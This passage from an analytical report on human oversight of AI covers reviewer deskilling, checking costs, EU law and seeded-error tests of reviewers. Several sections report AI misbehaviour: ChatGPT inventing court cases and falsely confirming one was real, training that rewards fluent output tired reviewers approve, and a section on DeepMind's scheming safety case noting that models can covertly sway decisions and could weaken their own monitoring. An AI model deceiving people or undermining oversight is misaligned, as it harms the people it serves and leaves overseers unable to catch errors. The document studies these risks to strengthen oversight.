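| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, although the two studies' intervals overlap (the Polish one runs from 0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it could have missed a smaller one.

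There are reasons not to treat it as a refutation. An earlier randomised trial in Sánchez's review found that detection software helped mostly with small adenomas, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors lose the habit of looking for the tiniest growths, a measure that counts only growths of 5 mm or more could easily miss the change. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, too few to draw conclusions about them individually.

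Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with the software improved doctors' later work, though their study was retrospective and included only six people. Overall, the colonoscopy research doesn't establish that AI causes a loss of skill, let alone that the loss is inevitable.

However, colonoscopy is a fairly mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because a doctor using detection software still guides the camera and inspects the bowel wall. By contrast, developers who approve an agent's commands may go months without writing a command themselves.

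### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person who supervises an agent does less of the thinking that builds and maintains expertise, such as looking for evidence and considering alternatives. In their view, she comes to rely on shortcuts, loses track of what the agent is doing, and becomes less able to step in.

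Companies often train and evaluate their AI systems on users' reactions, which can create a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and a company treats those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewer's job even harder. This can happen without any developer intending it if the company measures approval and reviewers approve work that is wrong.

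Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The most serious is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people will fail to adapt. The Norwegian doctors give the objection some support, since they had no measurable loss of skill after a period of using AI.

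Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but reject another objection, that these will solve the problem. They argue that a reviewer needs her critical faculties to use an explanation, and that the explanation can itself be wrong or anchor her judgement. An interface also can't help someone whose employer has given her a job she isn't qualified to do.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can build systems that reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that a common training method uses human ratings, which favour fluent and agreeable output. An organisation would also need a trustworthy check to know that a system was safe enough to leave unchecked, and reviewers whose judgement had already deteriorated couldn't provide it.

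The slogan is still stronger than the evidence for it. One of the studies they cite measured brain activity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a different task from reviewing an agent's work. Much of their evidence on agents is users' own reports of boredom and lost concentration. These reports show that the job is unpleasant and make a decline in skill plausible, but they don't measure one.

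### The cost of checking against doing

A reviewer who keeps all her skill may still gain nothing from having a system to review. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent for many of the tasks police forces want the AI to do.

Relins and Birks start with narrow AI, which performs one defined task. When a program gives a suspect a risk score, an officer doesn't recalculate it. She knows the program's measured error rate and contributes something different, such as facts about the person that the program never had. A language model that summarises a case file, however, does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in the summary, she must already know what it should contain or work it out from the file. Relins and Birks argue that the system's contribution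 is redundant if she already knows, and that otherwise she has to repeat the work it was supposed to save her.

A little arithmetic makes the claim more precise. Let *D* be the time it takes to do a task by hand, *C* the time it takes to check the system's result properly, and *r* the share of results that the reviewer rejects and then redoes. Using the system saves her time if

C + rD < D

Suppose an officer takes an hour to write a summary, and she rejects one in ten AI-written summaries and writes those herself. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she spends an average of 26 minutes per summary and saves more than half her time. If it takes 55 minutes, she spends an average of 61, which is longer than writing every summary herself. She can restore the saving by checking less thoroughly, but then she removes fewer errors. Relins and Birks are right that an organisation can't claim both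 the time saved by a quick check and the safety of a thorough one in the same business case.

Their argument works best for open-ended analysis. A summary can mislead by leaving out the one witness who saw something different, and the officer has to read the file to discover the omission. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with detecting things in images than with reasoning. Someone can check a highlighted spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

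*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial that fits this explanation. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians using it had access to better answers than their own but gained little from them. They may have dismissed good suggestions because they couldn't tell them from bad ones, but poor prompting could also account for the result. The trial didn't test either possibility.

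The argument fails where a result is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 takes a long search by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 1,009 × 1,013 gives that answer. Police work has similar tasks. If a general-purpose system searches 400 hours of camera footage for a red van and returns a time and a place, an officer can check that moment for a red van. The difference in effort is extreme for machine-checked mathematical proofs.

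Checking may be quick for only one of the possible answers. If the system reports that there is no red van in the footage, the officer must watch all 400 hours to be sure. She can quickly check each quotation in a summary against the file, but she can't quickly check whether the summary omits something important. A quick check can also cover only part of what matters. Relins and Birks cite a study in which AI-written code often passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use.

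How hard it is to check an AI's answer depends more on the question and the kind of answer than on whether the AI is narrow or general. A narrow program's risk score, for example, is practically impossible to check when the officer has to act on it, because nobody yet knows whether the suspect will reoffend. Confidence in the score comes from the program's past accuracy on similar cases, and the officer's review adds context.

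Repeating the work is also useful, unless the only aim is to save labour. Before MASAI, Sweden's screening programme paid two radiologists to read each examination because the second catches cancers that the first misses. A police force could reasonably have an officer and an AI system analyse the same file separately, then compare the results. The analysis would be better, but the force couldn't justify buying the system as a way to save officers' time.

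### Judging before seeing the answer

The most direct protection against anchoring is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the system's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and note that it also leaves a record of what she thought. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, built it into a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. The tool shows its evaluation only after the reviewer has completed hers. It places the two side by side, highlights the differences and links each of the AI's claims to a passage in the document. Zhang and colleagues say the links let her verify the claims without redoing the entire evaluation. But she has already done one herself by then, so the tool can improve her work but doesn't replace it. They demonstrated it on a paper submitted to a conference and didn't test whether it made reviewers more accurate.

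*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their initial readings. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it, and discussion there resolved the disagreement. This triple reading outperformed the conventional method.

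Recording a judgement doesn't stop people from changing it for the worse, so it matters how they resolve disagreements. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and declined for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed its influence but apparently not whether it had made their diagnoses more or less accurate.

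Forbidding reviewers to change their first answers after seeing the AI's output would be a poor solution. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed 500 brain-scan cases with and without AI. AI support changed 128 of their diagnoses, improving 104 and worsening 24, so holding them to their first answers would have kept more errors than it prevented. It makes more sense to treat the recorded disagreement as a sign that a case needs more evidence or another reviewer.

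Pre-commitment suits short judgements, such as whether to recall a patient, where the reviewer would have to examine the image anyway. For longer work, she can predict a few facts that would expose an error. The developer could write down roughly how many test records she expects the agent to delete, then check how many rows the command would affect. If she expected 200 and the command would affect 48,000, she has found a problem without having to write the command herself. If she doesn't know what number to expect, she isn't ready to approve the command.

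Compulsory steps can also become formalities. Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for reviewing research literature that makes users approve each stage. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. Participants were only reporting what they would do, but a reviewer with that attitude could easily type any number into the box to reach the next screen.

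A warning about particular answers demands less of people. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light came from outside the system under review, unlike a green tick derived from an agent's own account. It may be less useful for natural errors, because language models can make the same mistakes, and a green light would make a shared mistake more persuasive. The trial tested the traffic light and the accuracy figure together, so it can't separate their effects.

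### Practice without AI, and separate roles

To prevent a loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. This is a sensible response to Bainbridge, but nobody knows how much practice is enough, and the colonoscopy research leaves it unclear how much skill is at risk.

Unaided practice also carries a risk when it involves real cases. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of procedures before they had the software and 39.5% with it. If they had set aside every tenth procedure for unaided practice, some of those patients would have left with a polyp that the software would have helped to find. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids this and lets an organisation check whether unaided performance is falling. The developer could practise by writing deletion commands for a copy of the database, where a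 mistake would only waste her time.

Separating roles addresses a different threat to independence, the reviewer's own interest in saying yes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an output should not benefit from its approval. The developer does benefit, because she wants the records gone so that she can finish her task, and rejecting the command means more work for her.

A colleague without a deadline would have less reason to approve the command without checking it carefully. But he wouldn't know what she had meant by "old test records", and would have to ask her or accept the agent's interpretation. He could also be just as prone to anchoring, since he would also start from the agent's proposal. An organisation can get some of the benefit of both her knowledge and his lack of a deadline if the developer writes down which records she means before the agent starts, and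 the colleague compares the rows the command would delete with her description.

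## What law and safety engineering require, and how to test a reviewer

A reviewer who finds an error can prevent harm only if she has the authority and time to stop it. Suppose the developer's colleague compares the rows with her description and sees that the command would delete customer accounts. If only the developer can reject the command, he has to reach her before she clicks "approve". If a manager can overrule them both to meet a deadline, the command may still run. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, oversight exists in name only.

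A reviewer needs enough time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It alerted the safety driver only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. The driver had been looking at her phone, and the Board concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. The driver could therefore have done her job, but only by paying constant attention to a car that rarely needed her to act.

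A lack of authority is harder to see from outside. An approval screen can have a working "reject" button while the employer sets targets for how many items each reviewer clears per hour. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding careful oversight. An organisation could also check how often managers reversed past rejections. If they reversed most of them, reviewers have little authority in practice.

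### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written some of these conditions into law. Its AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

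- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stop button alone doesn't satisfy the last requirement. If the developer halts an agent halfway through moving customer accounts from one database to another, some may end up in neither.

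According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use these systems, have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article sets a detection rate or a minimum time per decision. The rule on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. That may not achieve much, since a 20-hour course didn't fully protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial from bad advice.

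The Act also relies on safeguards other than human oversight. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Several of them should lower the system's error rate before anyone reviews an output.

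Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match may do the most harm in those settings. Two reviewers can also make the same mistake if they both work from the same blurred picture.

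Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

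The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the heavy compliance burden partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Providers need those standards to know in detail what regulators will accept as effective oversight. The Omnibus also relaxes a general training duty, so that companies must take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy rather than ensure that they have it.

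### Real and nominal human involvement

European data-protection law already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Explicit consent is one exception, but someone who has consented can still ask for human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

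The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves decisions without reviewing them. European data-protection authorities anticipated this in their guidelines on automated decisions, finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

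In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which one company ran the algorithm and another employed the person who used its output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it hadn't made a decision, because the lender chose whether to lend.

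The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation the lender didn't have, while SCHUFA could withhold it.

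This test depends on what people do in practice as well as what they are free to do. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "endpoint action" for an arrangement in which a machine does a calculation and a person completes the task. A loan officer who receives a score and then decides fits this description, and formally the decision is hers. But if she follows the score almost every time, SCHUFA's calculation has in effect determined the outcome before she sees the case.

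The judgment leaves some hard cases. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. Its officers may have followed the score, or they may have examined each file and reached the same conclusion. A regulator could tell which by asking whether the officers had information that the score didn't use, and whether they decided differently when that information contradicted the score. Even if the officers' involvement is real in the legal sense, they can still miss most of the errors in the files they examine.

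### Oversight rules and blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Chiodo and colleagues summarise the three approaches he found: some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise human discretion, and some demand meaningful human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms and protect vendors and agencies from accountability.

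For example, suppose a city wants to buy a program that wrongly flags many families for benefit fraud. Officials would probably refuse to let the program cut off payments by itself. They may accept it if a caseworker has to confirm each flag, even though the program is no better and nobody has measured how many false flags caseworkers catch. Green would require the agency to justify its choice to use an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny before using the algorithm.

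His claim about legitimacy depends on his claim about performance. If tests showed that the caseworkers caught nearly all the false flags, the requirement would be protecting families. Until such tests are done, the officials are relying on it without knowing how well it works.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, because the person nearest the accident takes the blame despite having had limited control.

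The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board had criticised her inattention, but also Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. She had some control, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly. Chiodo and colleagues similarly warn against scapegoating the person in the loop, because many failures are beyond that person's control.

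Someone challenging a bad decision still needs a human decision-maker. If a credit agency confuses a borrower with somebody else, the borrower needs an official who can look at his evidence and change the result. When a named person made the decision, the borrower knows whom to ask for reasons, and a court can examine those reasons. The official can correct the error even if he is poor at spotting errors unprompted, because the borrower points it out.

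An appeal helps only people who learn about the decision and have the means to challenge it, and it comes too late if the harm is irreversible. It answers Elish's objection only if the named person had real power over the decision and the organisation remains liable too. The possibility of appeal is therefore a good reason to keep human decision-makers, but it isn't evidence that they catch errors beforehand.

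### Signatures on invented citations

Courts have long had a way to make a named person responsible for a document. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's legal arguments have a proper basis.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a client's claim against an airline, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without reading the cases it cited. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, in part because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

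LoDuca was qualified to check the citations and had the authority to withhold his signature. Looking the cases up in a legal database would have taken him minutes, so checking the work would have taken less effort than doing it. His signature made it easy for the court to hold him responsible, but he had signed without checking.

Sanctions may make other lawyers more careful, but court records can't show by how much. When someone removes invented cases from a draft before it is filed, the filing looks like any other, so only the failures attract attention. Those failures have continued, as in the Florida case where a lawyer said he had checked an AI-written draft and then submitted the wrong version.

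### The credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants also rely on people to prevent accidents, and their engineers quantify how often those people fail. In a method called layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous event would begin and multiply this by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. Suppose a tank would start to overfill once every ten years. If the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100, the tank will overflow about once in 10,000 years.

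Engineers commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, counts a safeguard only if it is effective, independent and auditable. Under IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries, engineers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the ordinary control system that runs the plant. If that system also produces the alarm, the same limit applies however good the operator is, because she can't respond to an alarm that never sounds.

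Independence means that whatever starts the accident must not also disable the operator's response. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck. The control-room display and the operators' alarms both depended on that gauge, so the display showed a safe level and no alarm sounded while the tank overflowed. Even an attentive operator relying on the display would have seen nothing wrong. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the filling, but it wasn't working either. The fuel vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people.

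The operator also needs time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. An alarm that would have been useful by itself is much less useful among so many others.

Finally, operators need training and a clear procedure for responding, and the plant has to confirm, for example through drills, that they can follow it in the time available.

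A reviewer at an approval box has a harder job than an operator with a well-designed alarm. The alarm alerts the operator to a problem, and a procedure usually sets out the response. The reviewer has to find the problem herself among requests that are nearly all harmless. A company that assumes she catches 90% of harmful commands gives an untested person the same credit that a chemical plant gives a trained operator with a specific alarm.

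The one-in-ten figure is a convention, and actual operators may do better or worse. But the conditions attached to it are useful anywhere, because they require an organisation to show that a person can do the job before counting her as a safeguard.

### DeepMind's reliance on human oversight

AI developers have started to publish their own safety cases. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of that argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, using an assurance method that Bloomfield had helped to develop.

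DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need basic awareness of its situation and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini fell short. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It said ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to succeed.

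Barrett and colleagues judged this reliance on human oversight unjustified. DeepMind hadn't specified who would review the model's work, who could approve or stop it, how quickly they could intervene, or how they would escalate a concern. A process engineer would need the same information before counting an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard.

The reviewers also doubted that models are enough like employees for the comparison to hold. Models work faster and can produce more than people can realistically read. Many copies of one model can share the same fault, whereas employees vary. Companies have economic reasons to relax approvals, and people's trust in AI tends to grow with use. The reviewers cited DeepMind's own finding that models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. They also warned that if AI helps write the software that monitors and logs AI,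 a scheming model could weaken the oversight meant to catch it.

The review cites two accidents to challenge the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after an erroneous software release sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

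CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was below $1 billion, the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm. Both accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage, and a saboteur could try to make sabotage look like an honest mistake. But nobody was trying to evade oversight in either case, so we can't use them to estimate how often those checks would catch a saboteur.

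The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or had published it only as research. DeepMind had also listed several of the weaknesses itself. The review therefore shows only that the published argument gives too little reason to rely on DeepMind's oversight, not that the oversight is ineffective. The reviewers ask for better evidence from developers whose safety cases depend on human review, including sample logs, near misses and proof that the controls operated in the setting concerned.

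### Testing with seeded errors

The most direct way to estimate a reviewer's miss rate is to plant known errors in her ordinary work and count how many she stops. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. Airports test screeners the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real passengers' bags. Anthropic's experiment also planted dangerous commands, but each tester saw only one, so it measured the group's miss rate and not any individual's.

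Suppose the developer stops all 29 of the errors planted in her approval requests. If her true miss rate were 10%, the probability of a perfect score would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and a higher miss rate would make it less likely. Her result therefore supports a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence. If she had stopped all of only 28 planted errors, the probability would have been 5.2%, just above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

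Catching all *n* seeded errors supports a miss rate below *m* if (1 − *m*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. The table shows how many seeded errors the test needs if the reviewer misses none or one.

| Claim about the miss rate | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good reviewer can easily fail such a test. Someone who misses 5% of errors has only a 23% chance of stopping all 29. Repeating the test until a reviewer passes, or reporting only the reviewers who pass, would invalidate the calculation. If 20 reviewers each miss 10% of errors, there is a 62% chance that at least one will stop all 29. The tester also needs to record false alarms.

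The result applies only to errors like the ones in the test. The insurer's reviewer missed 5% of errors on easy claims and 60% on hard ones. If the insurer planted all 29 errors in easy claims, she would have a 23% chance of catching them all, even though she misses about 52% of the errors the system actually makes.

The best source of realistic seeds is the system itself. The insurer could run it on old claims whose correct outcomes are known from independent evidence, and put the ones it gets wrong into the reviewer's queue. These would include errors that nobody would have thought to invent, in roughly the right mix of easy and hard to catch.

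With seeds like these, the insurer could also estimate how many real errors got past her. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this calculation for software testing in the early 1970s. Suppose she catches 48 of 100 seeded errors and 285 real ones over the same year. If she catches both kinds at the same rate, the system made about 285 ÷ 0.48 = 594 real errors, and about 309 got through, close to the example's true figure of 305.

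With only 100 seeds, the uncertainty in her detection rate alone gives the estimate a 95% interval from about 205 to 465 errors. Unrealistic seeds would distort the estimate more. If they were so easy that she caught 95 of them, the insurer would conclude that she had missed only 15 real errors.

Seeds should also be rare, because people catch more errors when errors are common. If one request in 100 contains a seed and the developer answers 100 requests a day, she will need 29 working days to see 29 of them. Her result would be an average over nearly six weeks, during which she might become more skilled or more tired.

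An error planted to test a reviewer must never take effect. In a working hospital, the software would have to intercept every planted diagnosis after the reviewer approved it, because any that reached a patient would be a real misdiagnosis.

Some seeded errors should be impossible to detect from the material the reviewer sees. For example, if the insurer planted a false medical report in a claim file, a reviewer who checked the decision against that file would approve it. A low score on these errors would point to a fault in the procedure, which training the reviewer to concentrate wouldn't fix.

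### Approval rates and review times

Seeded tests take effort. Most organisations already have records of approvals and review times, but these are much weaker evidence. Barrett and colleagues assess DeepMind's tests by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and the same question applies here.

A reviewer who misses 5% of harmful commands is about 600,000 times more likely to stop all 29 harmful commands planted as a test than one who misses 40%. But if harmful commands are rare and both reviewers raise the same number of false alarms, their approval rates will be almost identical.

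Changes over time can be more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They would also track whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often, and whether she still asks for more information when the stakes rise. Any of these changes could mean the reviewer is paying less attention, but some have innocent explanations. People get faster with practice, and they should disagree less with an agent that has improved.

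Review times are better evidence of a bad check than of a good one. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up routine payments, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a doctor who spends ten minutes on a file may be reading it carefully or doing something else.

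Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers of high-stakes decisions write a justification in their own words. A specific reason, such as the number of rows the developer expected to delete, is better evidence than a click that the developer checked the action. But the developer can paste in the agent's explanation, so somebody would have to read the justifications.

### Surveillance and gaming

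Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. An employer might collect data to improve oversight and later use it to decide whom to promote or dismiss. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If a company requires at least 30 seconds per review, reviewers can leave the window open for that long. If it expects them to reject 3% of requests, they can reject some harmless ones.

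Seeded errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find them. But if the planted claims all have the same date format, for example, she may learn to look for that format instead of for mistakes. Her score would then rise while she caught fewer real errors.

An employer can reduce these problems by telling reviewers that seeds exist without revealing which items they are, and by agreeing beforehand what happens when a reviewer misses one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. Reporting only group results would protect reviewers' privacy, but could hide one person who misses most errors. When the stakes are high, an employer probably needs individual results. Before holding a poor score against anyone, it should check whether that person had enough time and could have seen the error.

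A company that tests reviewers with seeded errors should also compare the results with errors found later through complaints and incidents. If a reviewer catches 95% of the seeded errors but customers report far more wrongly approved claims than expected at that rate, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot.

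## How inputs are verified independently

If the insurer's reviewer compares a decision with a false medical report, the decision looks correct and she approves it. To catch the error, someone has to check the report itself, perhaps by phoning the clinic named on it. Independent verification of inputs means checking an input against a source that neither the system nor the input's supplier controls, before anyone relies on the system's result. The phone call counts as independent only if the insurer looks up the clinic's number itself instead of using the one printed on the report.

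In the opinion piece *Don't Trust. Verify*, Rochia (2026) argues that AI governance has confused review with verification. Reviewing an output means judging whether it is acceptable, while verifying it means examining the process behind it, including the inputs, assumptions and alternatives. This standard is hard to meet, since it may be impossible to reconstruct how a language model reached its conclusion. Checking only the inputs is easier, because the insurer can phone the clinic without knowing how its AI system works.

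### Checking an input, step by step

The developer can start with the harm she wants to avoid, the loss of customer accounts, and list the inputs that could cause it if they were wrong. These include the database address in the configuration file, the column that marks each record as a test or a real customer, and her own request, because "old test records" is ambiguous. For each input, she can ask whether a different value would turn a harmless command into a harmful one. This keeps the list short, which matters because checking every input could take longer than doing the task by hand.

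Some inputs deserve a check because much of the later work depends on them. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compiles records of medical researchers' achievements. The agent needs to find each researcher's profile pages. If it picks someone else's page, the publications and grants it then collects may also belong to the wrong person.

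The next step is to find a second source with a different origin. The team's wiki may give the same database address as the configuration file, but if somebody copied the address from one to the other, the match is no evidence that the address is right. A better source would be the hosting company's list of databases, or a label that the administrator stored inside the database.

SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, a guide for engineers, advises that a verifier not share code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or runtime dependencies with the model it checks. The advice is about outputs, but the same reasoning applies to inputs, where the origin of the data also matters. A simple test of independence is to look for a single event, such as a typing mistake or a broken sensor, that would make an input and the source used to check it wrong in the same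 way.

The comparison has to happen before the decision and use the value the system will act on, since the file may change after the developer checks it. It's safer for software to take the address from the command and check it immediately before the command runs. Two addresses should match exactly, but two measurements rarely will, so engineers have to choose a tolerance. Widening it reduces false alarms but lets more real errors through.

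Finally, someone has to decide in advance what happens if the sources disagree or the second one is unavailable. Otherwise, whoever is working to a deadline will probably improvise a rule. When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, so the software could stop, take a safer action, consult a third source or ask a person. If the second source is unavailable, software that carries on has skipped the check. That is fine for a restaurant recommendation, but a missing answer should probably stop an irreversible deletion, just as a disagreement would.

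This procedure can also make the reviewer's job easier. A developer alerted that two addresses don't match is more like a plant operator with a specific alarm.

### Authenticity, integrity, accuracy and currency

An input can be reliable in one way and unreliable in another. The table separates four properties, using the configuration file as the example.

| Property | Question | How the file could fail |
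|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did it come from its stated source? | A stranger wrote it under a colleague's name |
| Integrity | Is it unaltered? | Someone changed the address after the colleague saved it |
| Accuracy | Is it true? | The colleague typed the wrong address |
| Currency | Is it still true? | The address led to a test database until last week, when the team moved customer accounts there |

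A common safeguard is a digital signature, which supports only authenticity and integrity. The signer keeps a private key secret, but anyone can have the matching public key. Her software uses the private key to turn the file's hash (the same kind of short code that can tie an approval to a version) into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature fits the file, and the test fails if even one character has changed.

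A successful test is strong evidence that the file is unaltered. It's also strong evidence of who signed it, provided the signer has kept her private key secret and the public key really is hers.

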